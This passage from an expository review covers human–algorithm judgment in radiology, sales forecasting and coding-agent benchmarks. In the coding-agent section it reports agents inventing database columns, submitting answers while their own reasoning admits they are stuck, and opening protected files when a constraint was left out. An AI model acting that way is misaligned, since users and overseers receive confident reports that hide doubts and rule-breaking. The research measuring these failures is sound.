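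The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, and a statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided readings raised this to 0.88. Yet seeing the AI's predictions had almost no average effect on the radiologists' own performance. They improved when the AI was almost certain that a condition was absent, but did worse when its prediction was intermediate. Someone who weighs evidence correctly should not do worse, on average, after receiving more of it, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions with their own judgments badly.

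### Two mistakes in combining opinions

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' reasoning with this model:

log-odds after seeing the AI's prediction = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds before)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. For a radiologist who reasons correctly, b and d both equal 1, and the evidence includes only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows.

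The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own, a tendency called *automation neglect* in the study. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The study calls this *signal dependence neglect*, which in effect counts the same evidence twice.

To illustrate the effect of these mistakes, suppose 10% of patients have a condition. In one case, the radiologist and the AI both rely only on the same shadow, so the AI adds no new information. In another, the AI has independent evidence that the condition is absent.

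| | Radiologist alone | AI alone | Correct combination | Combination with the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rely on the same shadow | 40% | 40% | 40% | 53% |
| AI has independent evidence | 30% | 2% | 7% | 23% |

With the shared shadow, the radiologist should stay at 40% but moves to 53% because she treats the AI's prediction as confirmation. With independent evidence, she should drop to 7% but stops at 23%. Radiologists who only underweighted the AI would still benefit from it, though less than they should. Double counting shared evidence, however, can leave them worse off than with no AI.

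Double counting can push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose she puts the probability at 70% because of a large shadow, and the AI gives 40%. Compared with the usual 10%, the AI's figure seems to support the diagnosis. But if the AI usually gives higher figures for shadows like this one, 40% is a reason to lower her estimate. By the researchers' calculations, the AI's prediction was misleading in this way in 22.5% of cases, and in those cases it increased the radiologists' average distance from the standard by 0.042, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, the radiologists moved in the right direction but not too far, and the distance fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, they moved in the right direction but were at risk of going too far, and the distance rose by 0.032. Averaged over all cases, these changes almost cancel out.

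Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists lowered their probability for a condition when the AI was confident that it was absent, which is also where the AI helped most. This counts against a possibility the researchers considered, that radiologists avoid ruling anything out, perhaps for fear of being sued. If that were so, the AI's prediction could only have raised their probabilities.

### Assigning each case to a person or the AI

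The obvious way to avoid these mistakes is to stop asking radiologists to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment. The AI alone did better than radiologists who had its prediction when it was confident that a condition was absent, but radiologists did better without its prediction when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues therefore favour assigning most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, unless training can correct the mistakes.

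The best way to split cases between the AI and radiologists depends on the cost of missing a condition. If a radiologist's reading costs about $10 and missing cloudy areas in the lungs costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every case, the split that minimised diagnostic losses was more accurate and saved about $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time. If radiologists combined evidence perfectly, many more cases would go to them with the AI's prediction.

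This arrangement can miss facts outside the AI's data, because the hospital would assign cases according to the AI's prediction, which depends only on the X-ray. If a patient's X-ray looks clear but the history suggests disease, the case would probably go to the AI, and no radiologist would read the history. The AI's good average results when it is confident suggest that such patients are rare or hard to recognise, but a radiologist's extra information matters most for them. A hospital could send a case to a radiologist whenever the referring doctor's notes contain certain warning signs, though the experiment did not test such a rule.

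Results also varied around the average, with 48% of radiologists doing better with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which reanalyzed data on these radiologists, found that those with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. This is some reason to think training could help.

Doctors may also change how they use an AI as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust it, or may have stopped checking as carefully. Patient mortality did not change.

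### Experts as judges of experts

Agarwal and colleagues measured agreement with five specialists, not accuracy. They accept that this standard is not the literal truth but argue that nothing better is available. For instance, only imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy can show that a heart is enlarged. Where a definitive test exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect are ill, which brings back the selective labels problem. The researchers also argue that patients would probably benefit if diagnoses came closer to the combined opinion of several highly experienced specialists, and note that American regulators often use similar standards to evaluate medical AI.

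Their results held up when they changed the standard by using the specialists' average probability directly, lowering the threshold from 50% to 30%, keeping only the clear-cut cases, or replacing the specialists with other participants in the experiment. These checks address borderline cases and the choice of specialists, but every version still relies on radiologists' opinions.

This particularly affects the result on clinical history, because the five specialists had the history too. If a referring doctor's note wrongly suggested pneumonia, it could mislead both the specialists and the participants, and their agreement would then look like greater accuracy. Some of the 4.0% gain could come from this. Giving the specialists the history also made the comparison harder for the AI, which had no history. The problem has less effect on the finding that radiologists combine the evidence badly,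 because that finding is about adding the AI's predictions, which the specialists did not use.

The collapsed-lung study has a similar weakness. Five radiologists voted on the right answer, so when a sixth "correctly" clears a patient, their agreement may partly reflect training and habits that all six share. The emergency-room study used deaths, treatments and readmissions instead, which makes it more convincing on this point, even though admission can affect treatment.

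Later scans can provide another check. When radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. Many of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but some of the clots may have been real and cleared with treatment before the second scan.

### Finding the missing column

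Doctors' judgements can reveal that an algorithm lacks a fact, but not which fact. If a model works in one place and fails in another, the pattern of its errors can offer a clue to what is missing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this with American census data in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. They used nine features, such as education and occupation, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year.

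A model can lose accuracy in a new place because the mix of people is different, for example if fewer of them went to college. It can also lose accuracy because people with the same features have different outcomes there, which often means that the data lack a relevant variable. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) provides a way to measure how much of the loss comes from each cause. The distinction matters because giving some existing cases more weight can help with a different mix of people but cannot supply a missing variable.

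When Wang and colleagues applied models from California to Puerto Rico, the main problem was that similar people had different incomes in the two places. To find out which people this affected most, they trained a model on each place, compared the two models' predictions for people with the same features, and looked for a simple description of the group whose predictions differed most. The group was mainly college graduates in business, education and similar work.

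The researchers suspected that the missing variable was how well a person speaks English, because such jobs usually require good communication and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish. The census survey had asked about this, but the standard dataset for the task left it out. Adding English proficiency substantially reduced the loss of accuracy that came from similar people having different incomes. All 22 kinds of algorithm they tested did better in Puerto Rico with this information. In an expanded version of the study, algorithms designed to cope with changes between places did no better than ordinary ones.

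Knowing where a model fails also helps when nobody can guess the missing variable. When the researchers added 250 people from Puerto Rico to the training data, accuracy improved more if all 250 came from the problem group than if they were chosen at random. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) explores converting each person's data into text for a language model and adding background information about the new place that may make up for missing variables.

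These methods need at least some data with known outcomes from the new place, so they cannot reveal a problem before the first failures. A variable that helps in one place may not help in another. When Wang and colleagues applied the California models to South Dakota, adding English proficiency made no significant difference.

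## Sales forecasts and events missing from past data

Employees often learn about a change before it appears in the data. A sales manager may know that a promotion starts next month, that a large customer is leaving, or that a ban takes effect in March. The sales history contains none of this, so a forecast based only on that history will miss it. Companies have long let staff adjust forecasts by hand to account for such events, and researchers have compared tens of thousands of these adjustments with actual sales. More recently, researchers have tried giving the missing facts to language models in plain words.

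### How a forecast extends the past

Many companies use *exponential smoothing*, which corrects the last forecast by a fraction of its error:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest sales − old forecast)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the forecast reacts to new sales. More elaborate versions also track trends and seasons, but they still depend on past patterns continuing.

Suppose a garden supplier sells about 1,000 bottles of a weedkiller each month. Its system uses an α of 0.2, and its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 50 bottles. In January, the government announces that from 1 March only licensed professionals may buy the product. Gardeners stock up, and February sales reach 1,300. The system then raises its March forecast to 1,000 + 0.2 × 300 = 1,060, even though sales are about to fall sharply. The supplier's planner knows about the restriction and knows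 that professionals usually buy about 300 bottles a month, so she lowers the forecast to 300.

| | Actual sales | System's forecast | Forecast after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 1,300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| March | 280 | 1,060 | 300 |
| April | 300 | 904 | 300 |
| May | 310 | 783 | 300 |

Without the adjustment, the forecast for June would still be 689. The system does lower its forecasts as the restriction reduces sales, but they remain badly wrong for months.

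The stated error range is based on the size of past errors, none of which came from a month when most customers could not buy the product, so it gives no warning of such a month. A 95% range usually extends about two standard deviations either way, which here means 962 to 1,158 bottles for March. Recalculating the range from 25 months of errors, including February's, would widen it only to about 908 to 1,212.

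*Prediction intervals too narrow*, a blog post by the statistician Rob Hyndman, lists four sources of uncertainty in such forecasts: random variation, imprecise estimates of the model's parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the data will continue. The usual calculation covers only the first. Hyndman found that, even with no known event ahead, ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained only 71% to 87% for one common family of models. Simulations could account for the second and third sources, but a simulation based on past sales cannot reveal a new law.

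The planner knows the date of the restriction but has to estimate its effect. Her estimate for March was nearly right, but she missed the rush in February. How much human adjustments help therefore depends on both what people know and how well they estimate the effects of events.

### Four companies and 66,000 forecasts

The best-known evidence comes from *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), which covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in Britain: a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. In each company, software produced a forecast for every product, and staff could then change it. On average, the changes improved accuracy in three of the four companies.

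An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), covers 66,068 forecasts, including 55,740 from the retailer. The retailer's staff changed 14% of forecasts in one product group and 8% in another. The drug company changed 63%, the cleaning company 61% and the food manufacturer 92%. Across all the forecasts, staff changed 19%. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give an average of 75%, but this can only be a rough figure for the three manufacturers.

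The table shows how the manufacturers' adjustments turned out. Errors are percentages of actual sales, and the averages leave out the most extreme cases.

| | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after | Changed in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that staff raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Forecasts that staff lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28.3% |

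Lowering a forecast clearly helped. Raising one reduced the median error slightly but increased the average error, because a minority of the raised forecasts were badly wrong. Together, the adjustments cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points. The 2006 figures imply that if staff had been allowed only to lower forecasts, the gain would have been about 9 points across all the forecasts they changed. Fildes and Goodwin put it at more than 20 points, but that is the gain on the lowered forecasts alone.

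Percentage errors also exaggerate the contrast between raising and lowering forecasts. A forecast of 1,000 for a product that sells 100 is off by 900%, while a forecast that is too low can't be off by more than 100%. The share of changes in the wrong direction doesn't have this problem, and on that measure the manufacturers' increases were only moderately worse than their reductions.

The manufacturers' staff chose the right direction more often when they made larger changes to the forecasts. When a change was larger than the median, they were right for 74% of increases and 79% of reductions. For smaller changes, they were right for 55% of increases and 63% of reductions, so the direction of a small increase was right only slightly more often than chance.

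### Optimism and tinkering

Fildes and Goodwin blame the bad increases mainly on optimism. Staff who estimate the effect of a promotion tend to share the enthusiasm of their colleagues in sales and marketing. The data fit this explanation, since 66% of the manufacturers' raised forecasts turned out too high, compared with 46% of the lowered ones. The researchers found no evidence that staff had expected promotions to work too soon.

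The researchers attribute many small changes to tinkering. Some planners seemed to adjust a forecast just to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then accept the rest as they tire. People also find reasons for random movements in a sales graph, which makes them too confident about correcting the forecast. A large change takes more nerve because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, so planners are more likely to have solid information before they make one.

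This is a plausible account of why large changes work better, but the study did not record what information staff had. It used the size of a change as a stand-in for how reliable the information was, so a planner who made a large change based on bad information would count as well informed.

When the retailer's staff raised a forecast, they were often estimating how much stock would prevent the shops from running out, which should be higher than expected sales. This explains better than extreme optimism does why their increases doubled the average error from 32% to 65%. The staff called both the stock estimates and the sales estimates "forecasts", so other managers could easily have misread them.

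Small changes may also do less harm than the main finding suggests. When Fildes and colleagues used later data to test cancelling the smaller half of all changes, accuracy did not improve. Where manufacturers had lowered forecasts, cancelling the small changes raised the average error from 29.8% to 36.0%. Many of these reductions had been in the right direction but not large enough. The better argument against small changes is that they take time, since the drug company alone spent about 80 person-hours a month in forecast meetings.

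### Later evidence

Other studies also mostly find that lowering a forecast helps more than raising it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews a 2021 study of a British drug company, where large reductions to forecasts improved accuracy, while increases, especially small ones, made it worse on average. It also describes earlier studies of a British healthcare company whose managers were good at choosing which forecasts to change but tended to be too optimistic.

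*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), the largest test so far, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Reductions usually helped, particularly large ones, but increases were again more likely to do harm. The study found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less useful cues. A 2024 conference abstract on the same research suggests one possible reason for an adjustment is a large error in the previous forecast.

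Planners can have extra facts and still make poor changes to a forecast, like the bail judges who overruled an algorithm. But these averages combine adjustments for known events with adjustments based on a hunch. A ban with a published start date is as easy to check as Meehl's broken leg, and the data give planners no reason to ignore it.

### Remedies for bad adjustments

One remedy is to make people justify each change to the statistical forecast. In the experiment reported in Goodwin's *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), accuracy improved when people had to record a reason for each change, and also when the forecast stood unless they explicitly asked to change it. Asking for the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast worked less well.

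Companies seem to find it harder in practice to record their reasons for changing forecasts. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Three had software with a notes feature, yet staff could not use their notes to explain past changes.

Good records would also let planners estimate the effect of an event from similar past events. The weedkiller planner could look up how sales changed when the government restricted another garden chemical, including in the month before the rule took effect. Fildes and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people make better estimates when software shows them past promotions and their effects, but staff at the companies they studied treated each event as unique. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*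 (2024) describes two case studies in which a structured way of including managers' judgement beat both unaided adjustments and purely statistical forecasts.

A company can also correct the adjustments automatically. The simplest rule is to halve every change. On later data from the manufacturers, this reduced the average error of raised forecasts from 42.5% to 38.1%, but increased that of lowered forecasts from 29.8% to 49.3%, because staff were already lowering them too little. A statistical model that learned how much weight to give each company's changes did better, with errors of 32.9% for raised forecasts and 28.6% for lowered ones. But the software's original forecasts had an average error of 32.3% in the cases where staff raised them, so ignoring the increases would have worked about as well. The 2025 study also found that correcting for bias helped. Fildes and colleagues warn that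 staff may put in less effort, or exaggerate their changes, once they know that a formula will correct them.

### Telling a language model in plain words

A planner who learns that only professionals may buy a product from March has to turn that fact into a number to adjust the forecast. A language model can take the fact as a written sentence, along with the sales history, and produce a new forecast. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) has a model revise a statistical forecast, as planners traditionally do, but limits which changes it can make and requires evidence for them.

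Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 forecasting tasks by hand for *Context is Key* to test whether models can use such sentences. Each task pairs a series of numbers with a text needed for a good forecast. In one task, the numbers are daily withdrawals from a cash machine, and the text states that the machine will be unavailable during a certain period. The researchers set the withdrawals in that period to zero, so a model that ignores the text will get them wrong. People who reviewed a sample of the tasks judged the text relevant in 95% of cases.

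A model produces 25 possible futures for each task, and the score rewards it for putting them close to the truth without false certainty. The score builds on a standard measure, the *continuous ranked probability score*:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the actual value, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E is the average over such draws. Lower scores are better. In the weedkiller example, actual sales in March are 280. If every draw is 1,060, the score is 780, and if every draw is 300, it is 20. If half the draws are 1,060 and half are 300, the score is 400 − 190 = 210. A forecast that gives the ban a 50% chance of applying therefore scores much better than one that ignores the ban.

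When the text concerns only part of the forecast period, Williams and colleagues count that part for half of the accuracy score, however short it is. Three days of closure in a month then count as much as the other 27. The researchers also add a heavy penalty for any forecast that breaks a limit stated in the text, for example by predicting more sales than the available stock allows.

The best model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, improved its score by 67.1% when it had the text. It scored 0.159, where lower is better, compared with about 0.33 for the best models that used only numbers. Without the text, it did worse than many of those models, so its advantage came from its use of the text.

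The researchers counted a forecast as a significant failure if it missed by at least five times the range of the true values. GPT-4o did well on most tasks, but a few such failures, including one on a task whose text used scientific notation, worsened its average score to 0.274. On tasks that described causes and effects, it scored 0.858, worse than every model that used only numbers, even though the researchers capped the worst scores. A company that let such a model change thousands of forecasts could lose more from a few huge errors than it gained from the other changes, much as the manufacturers did when they raised forecasts.

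### Models that know the future change

These models date from 2024. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 10,000 forecasts that were difficult to make from past data alone. The researchers gave the models a short structured summary of what actually happened in each forecast period, including the overall trend and range, and the timing and size of sudden changes. With this summary, GPT-5.6 Sol's error fell by 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8's by 29.6%.

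The weedkiller restriction would be a *mean shift*, a lasting move to a new level. For forecasts with at least one such shift, descriptions of the sudden changes reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error by about two thirds. The same kind of description slightly increased its error on long forecasts with changes in seasonal patterns. The model also produced the right number of values in only about 40% of long forecasts. An agent that worked much as human planners do, first calling a statistical forecaster and then editing the result with code, avoided this problem and had the lowest error overall.

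These gains are close to a best case because the summaries come from the actual outcome. A planner in January knows that a ban is coming, but not exactly where sales will settle. *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) also generates its texts from actual outcomes, then discards those that don't improve forecasts. Such data can be used to test whether a model uses a helpful fact, but not how often facts help in practice or how well a model estimates an effect that nobody has described.

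### Finding the announcement

In practice, a system may have to find a fact before it can use it. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tests this by hiding the useful facts for 279 forecasting tasks among more than 10,000 artificial documents, most of which are misleading. For the weedkiller, a misleading document might describe a restriction on another product, or a restriction that ended last year.

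Codex, OpenAI's agent, recovered 27.9% of the useful evidence, and the other four search systems recovered less than 5%. Codex retrieved about half of the right documents, so it often had the right page but failed to extract the useful evidence. On the 80 tasks that experts wrote, it found 26.0% of the evidence about the past but only 15.9% of the evidence about the future, such as announced policies and scheduled maintenance. Announcements may be harder to find because the past numbers contain no sign of them.

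Bad searches made forecasts worse than no search. A Gemini model had an error score of 0.341 with only the numbers and 0.253 with the correct text. The score rose to 0.649 with results from the weakest search system and was 0.336 with Codex's results, hardly better than with no text.

In *CastWorld*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, tools for looking up events, background knowledge and similar past cases. The models could keep searching after making a first forecast, but 12 of the 15 did so in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. This matters because a first forecast can reveal what information is missing, for instance when it predicts normal sales for a month in which most customers can't buy. In a separate test with one model, information about events improved forecasts of retail sales more than forecasts of physical processes such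 as wind power.

The models also made some needless changes. GPT-6 Astra changed the numbers in its forecast in 19 of 48 tasks, and in four of those 19, the revision it submitted was worse than its first forecast. The human planners had a worse record, although their tasks were different.

### Public and private facts about the future

New laws, holiday dates, weather forecasts and most strike announcements are public. A system with web search can find them without help, and better search should reduce the errors that come from missing them.

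Other facts are private to the company. A promotion may appear in a marketing calendar, which a system can check if someone gives it access. But if a customer has told only one sales representative that it plans to leave, the system can't find that out until the representative writes it down.

A single forecast often needs both kinds of information. A search could turn up the weedkiller restriction, but the planner's figure of 300 bottles also depended on the supplier's own records of who buys the product. Suppose the largest professional customer, which takes 200 of those bottles, has told the supplier's sales representative that it will switch suppliers in April. The correct forecast for April is about 100, but even a very capable system would still predict 300 if it had only the public announcement and the customer records.

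The benchmarks cover facts that are already written down. *Context is Key* and *GIFT-Eval-CTX* give the model these facts, while *Dr-CiK* and *CastWorld* let it look them up. Some of the facts, such as a planned repair, would be private in a real company, but in the tests the model can get them as easily as public ones. None of the four benchmarks includes a sales representative the model could ask, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could get the April forecast right.

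## Coding agents given incomplete instructions

A *coding agent* is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. Unlike the models in the forecasting tests, it can usually ask questions of the person who assigned the work, as in products such as Claude Code and Codex. Asking can uncover a fact that nobody has recorded, but only if the agent notices that something is missing, asks about the right thing and gets a correct answer.

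### Tasks with pieces missing

In April 2026, researchers at the company Scale AI released HiL-Bench, a test of whether agents ask for help when they need it. Half of its 300 tasks involve changing software and half writing database queries (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026, *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*). Experts took complete tasks from older tests and created three to five gaps in each, 1,131 in all.

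In 42% of the gaps, a necessary value is missing. For example, one task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", but the instructions don't define how many seconds count as quick. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East", since people draw that boundary differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as when a request for statistics on northern California schools names schools in southern California.

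The experts rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection. They kept a task only if the models they tried solved it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model solved it nearly 90% of the time when given all the missing information. So an agent that fails such a task most likely failed to get that information.

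To get the missing information, the agent can call a tool named "ask human". The tool runs another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets one of the gaps, the tool returns the prepared answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A broad request for more detail gets no answer, and a question that covers two gaps resolves only one.

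Agents discover most of the gaps only while working. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and the question tool but no access to the databases, it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of what it needs.

### Scoring the questions

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions in two ways. *Precision* is the share of its questions that target a real gap, and *recall* is the share of the gaps that it resolves. The combined score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

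Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here is how three agents would score on a task with five gaps:

| Questions asked | Useful questions | Gaps resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50 | 4 | 4 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |

With an ordinary average, the agent that asked 50 questions would score 44%, more than half the score of the agent that resolved the same gaps with five. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent cannot score well by asking a person too many questions.

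### What the models of early 2026 did

The researchers tested four leading models of early 2026. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
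| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The pass rates are low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would have about a 36% chance of doing so at least once, which is close to Claude's actual 39.3% on database tasks.

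Trinh and colleagues suggest that the software tasks were harder because they resemble ordinary engineering. A model has learned many common ways to build things, so it can fill a gap with a standard solution without any sign that something is wrong. A missing definition is easier to notice when a term, such as "quick pit stops", depends on how an organisation defines it.

A language model sorted more than 3,600 failures by type, and the types differed between models. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs and rarely asked questions. In one task, GPT-5.4 was supposed to find mentorship badges, but it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another, according to the documentation, the database had no column on economic resilience, but GPT-5.4 wrote a query that used one anyway.

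Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, but nearly two thirds of them did not address the missing information. Without the question tool, 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's database failures involved pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. In nine of these, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer. This happened about as often with the tool, in eight cases out of 20. The numbers are small, but they fit the earlier finding that a model's final answer often omits doubts expressed in its reasoning.

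### Newer models

Later models score much higher. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, as of 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra 65.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.7 for GPT-5.4. These appear to be pass rates over both kinds of task. But Opus 4.6 had a combined pass rate of only 24% in the original study, so it is safer to compare the page's scores with each other than with the table above.

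The improvement in asking has not been steady from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3, three points below the older Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3, down from 39.7 for GPT-5.5. Each score has a margin of error of about five or six points, so the Opus drop could easily be chance, but the GPT drop is harder to dismiss. Some of the recent progress may also come from training on similar tasks, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public.

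Writing the code is no longer the main difficulty. On Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page in October 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of software engineering with complete instructions, but scored 57.0 on HiL-Bench. The two tests use different tasks and tools, so incomplete instructions may explain only part of the 42-point gap.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

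An agent can notice when a HiL-Bench task leaves out a fact. If it looks for the definition of "quick", it will not find one, and the failed search is a reason to ask. Some missing facts give no such signal, including *tacit knowledge*, the know-how and conventions that people follow without having written them down. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) studied how tacit knowledge causes problems for coding agents.

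In the researchers' main example, an agent had to write a function that sets up a question-answering engine. The engine finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and passes them to a language model. The researchers gave the agent the source code of everything the function depended on and a summary of that code. The agent's function ran without an error and returned an engine as requested, but it failed every test.

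The agent's code had broken two unwritten agreements between parts of the project, one of which concerned the search. The search engine matches questions with passages by converting both into lists of numbers. Another module puts each user's question into a standard template before converting it, so passages must go through the same template for the two sets of numbers to be comparable. The agent's function converted the passages without the template. The conversion worked, but the searches returned worse results.

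The other agreement concerned the language model. The agent's function passed the model directly to the engine, which was all the engine needed. But other modules, including one that breaks complicated questions into simpler ones, look up the model in a shared register. The function never added the model to that register, so those modules silently switched to a default model and produced wrong results.

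Nothing in this task would have prompted the agent to ask a question. The request was clear, each component accepted the agent's input, and the fallback to the default model produced no error message. The agent's written reasoning showed no doubt about either agreement. The agent would have had to suspect that passages needed the template before it could ask whether they did. The project's developers could have answered at once, but they might not have thought to mention the template unasked, because following it had become a habit.

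### Learning the rules by practice

New developers often learn such rules by breaking them and seeing what goes wrong. Jiang's group built a system, also called PRAXIS, that puts an agent through something similar before its real work begins:

1. The system picks existing functions in the project, favouring those that contain business rules or have many connections to other code.
2. It deletes the body of a function and asks the agent to rewrite it from a description.
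3. It runs the original and the rewritten version on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ.
4. The agent revises its version, for up to three rounds. If differences remain, it gets to see the original.
5. The agent writes down the rule behind each difference, with the evidence for it and the situation in which it applies.

The system attaches each rule to the relevant code and to connected code where it also applies. When an agent opens that code, the rule appears automatically. An ordinary search tool would not solve the problem, because the agent would need some indication that a rule applies before searching for it.

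The researchers tested this on programming tasks from specialised projects and excluded the functions used in the test from the practice. An agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1% of the tasks by itself, 32.1% with PRAXIS, and 27.5% when the system extracted rules by reading the code instead of practising on it. Practice therefore accounted for less than half of the gain. The gain also depended on the model. GPT-5.5's score rose from 16.0% to 42.8%, while Qwen3.6-Plus's rose by only 1.5 points.

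Two engineers reviewed 75 of the extracted rules and rated them 4.3 out of 5 for truthfulness on average, so most were sound but some were doubtful. When the system extracts the same rule twice, it counts the repetition as confirmation and combines two rules with 70% confidence into one with 91%. That calculation assumes the two extractions are independent evidence. If a single model misread the code the same way twice, the mistaken rule would still get a higher confidence score.

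In principle, the agent could have worked out both agreements, since it had access to every file, including the one with the template module. Nobody had written down the rule that connected the modules, but the working code followed it, so an agent could learn it through practice. Practice can't teach an agent facts that aren't reflected in the code, such as a promise to a customer or a decision from this morning's meeting.

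### Which gaps questions can repair

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compares what happens when different parts of an instruction are ambiguous or missing. It has seven versions of each of its 48 tasks. One version is complete, and the others have an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraints. The goal is the result the user wants, the context includes facts such as which data source to use, and the constraints are rules such as which files the agent must not open.

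The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with each of four *harnesses*, the programs that manage a model's tools and control what text it receives. With three runs of each combination, the total was 20,160 runs. They checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it obeyed all the constraints, including any the instructions left out.

| | Finished | Obeyed the constraints | Both | Both, estimated with questions answered |
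|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A missing goal usually stops the work, so the user can tell that something is wrong. But when a constraint was missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, and every finished task broke a rule. In one scheduling task, the incomplete instructions left out a ban on accessing protected information. An agent that opens the protected files and produces a good schedule will look successful to anyone who checks only the schedule.

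When an agent breaks a rule, the user bears the consequences even if nobody told the agent about the rule and it may seem unfair to fault it. The comparison shows where leaving out instructions does the most harm. Huang's group advises users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may use.

The last column is an estimate, because nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. Where an agent asked something, the researchers replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of that task:

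estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

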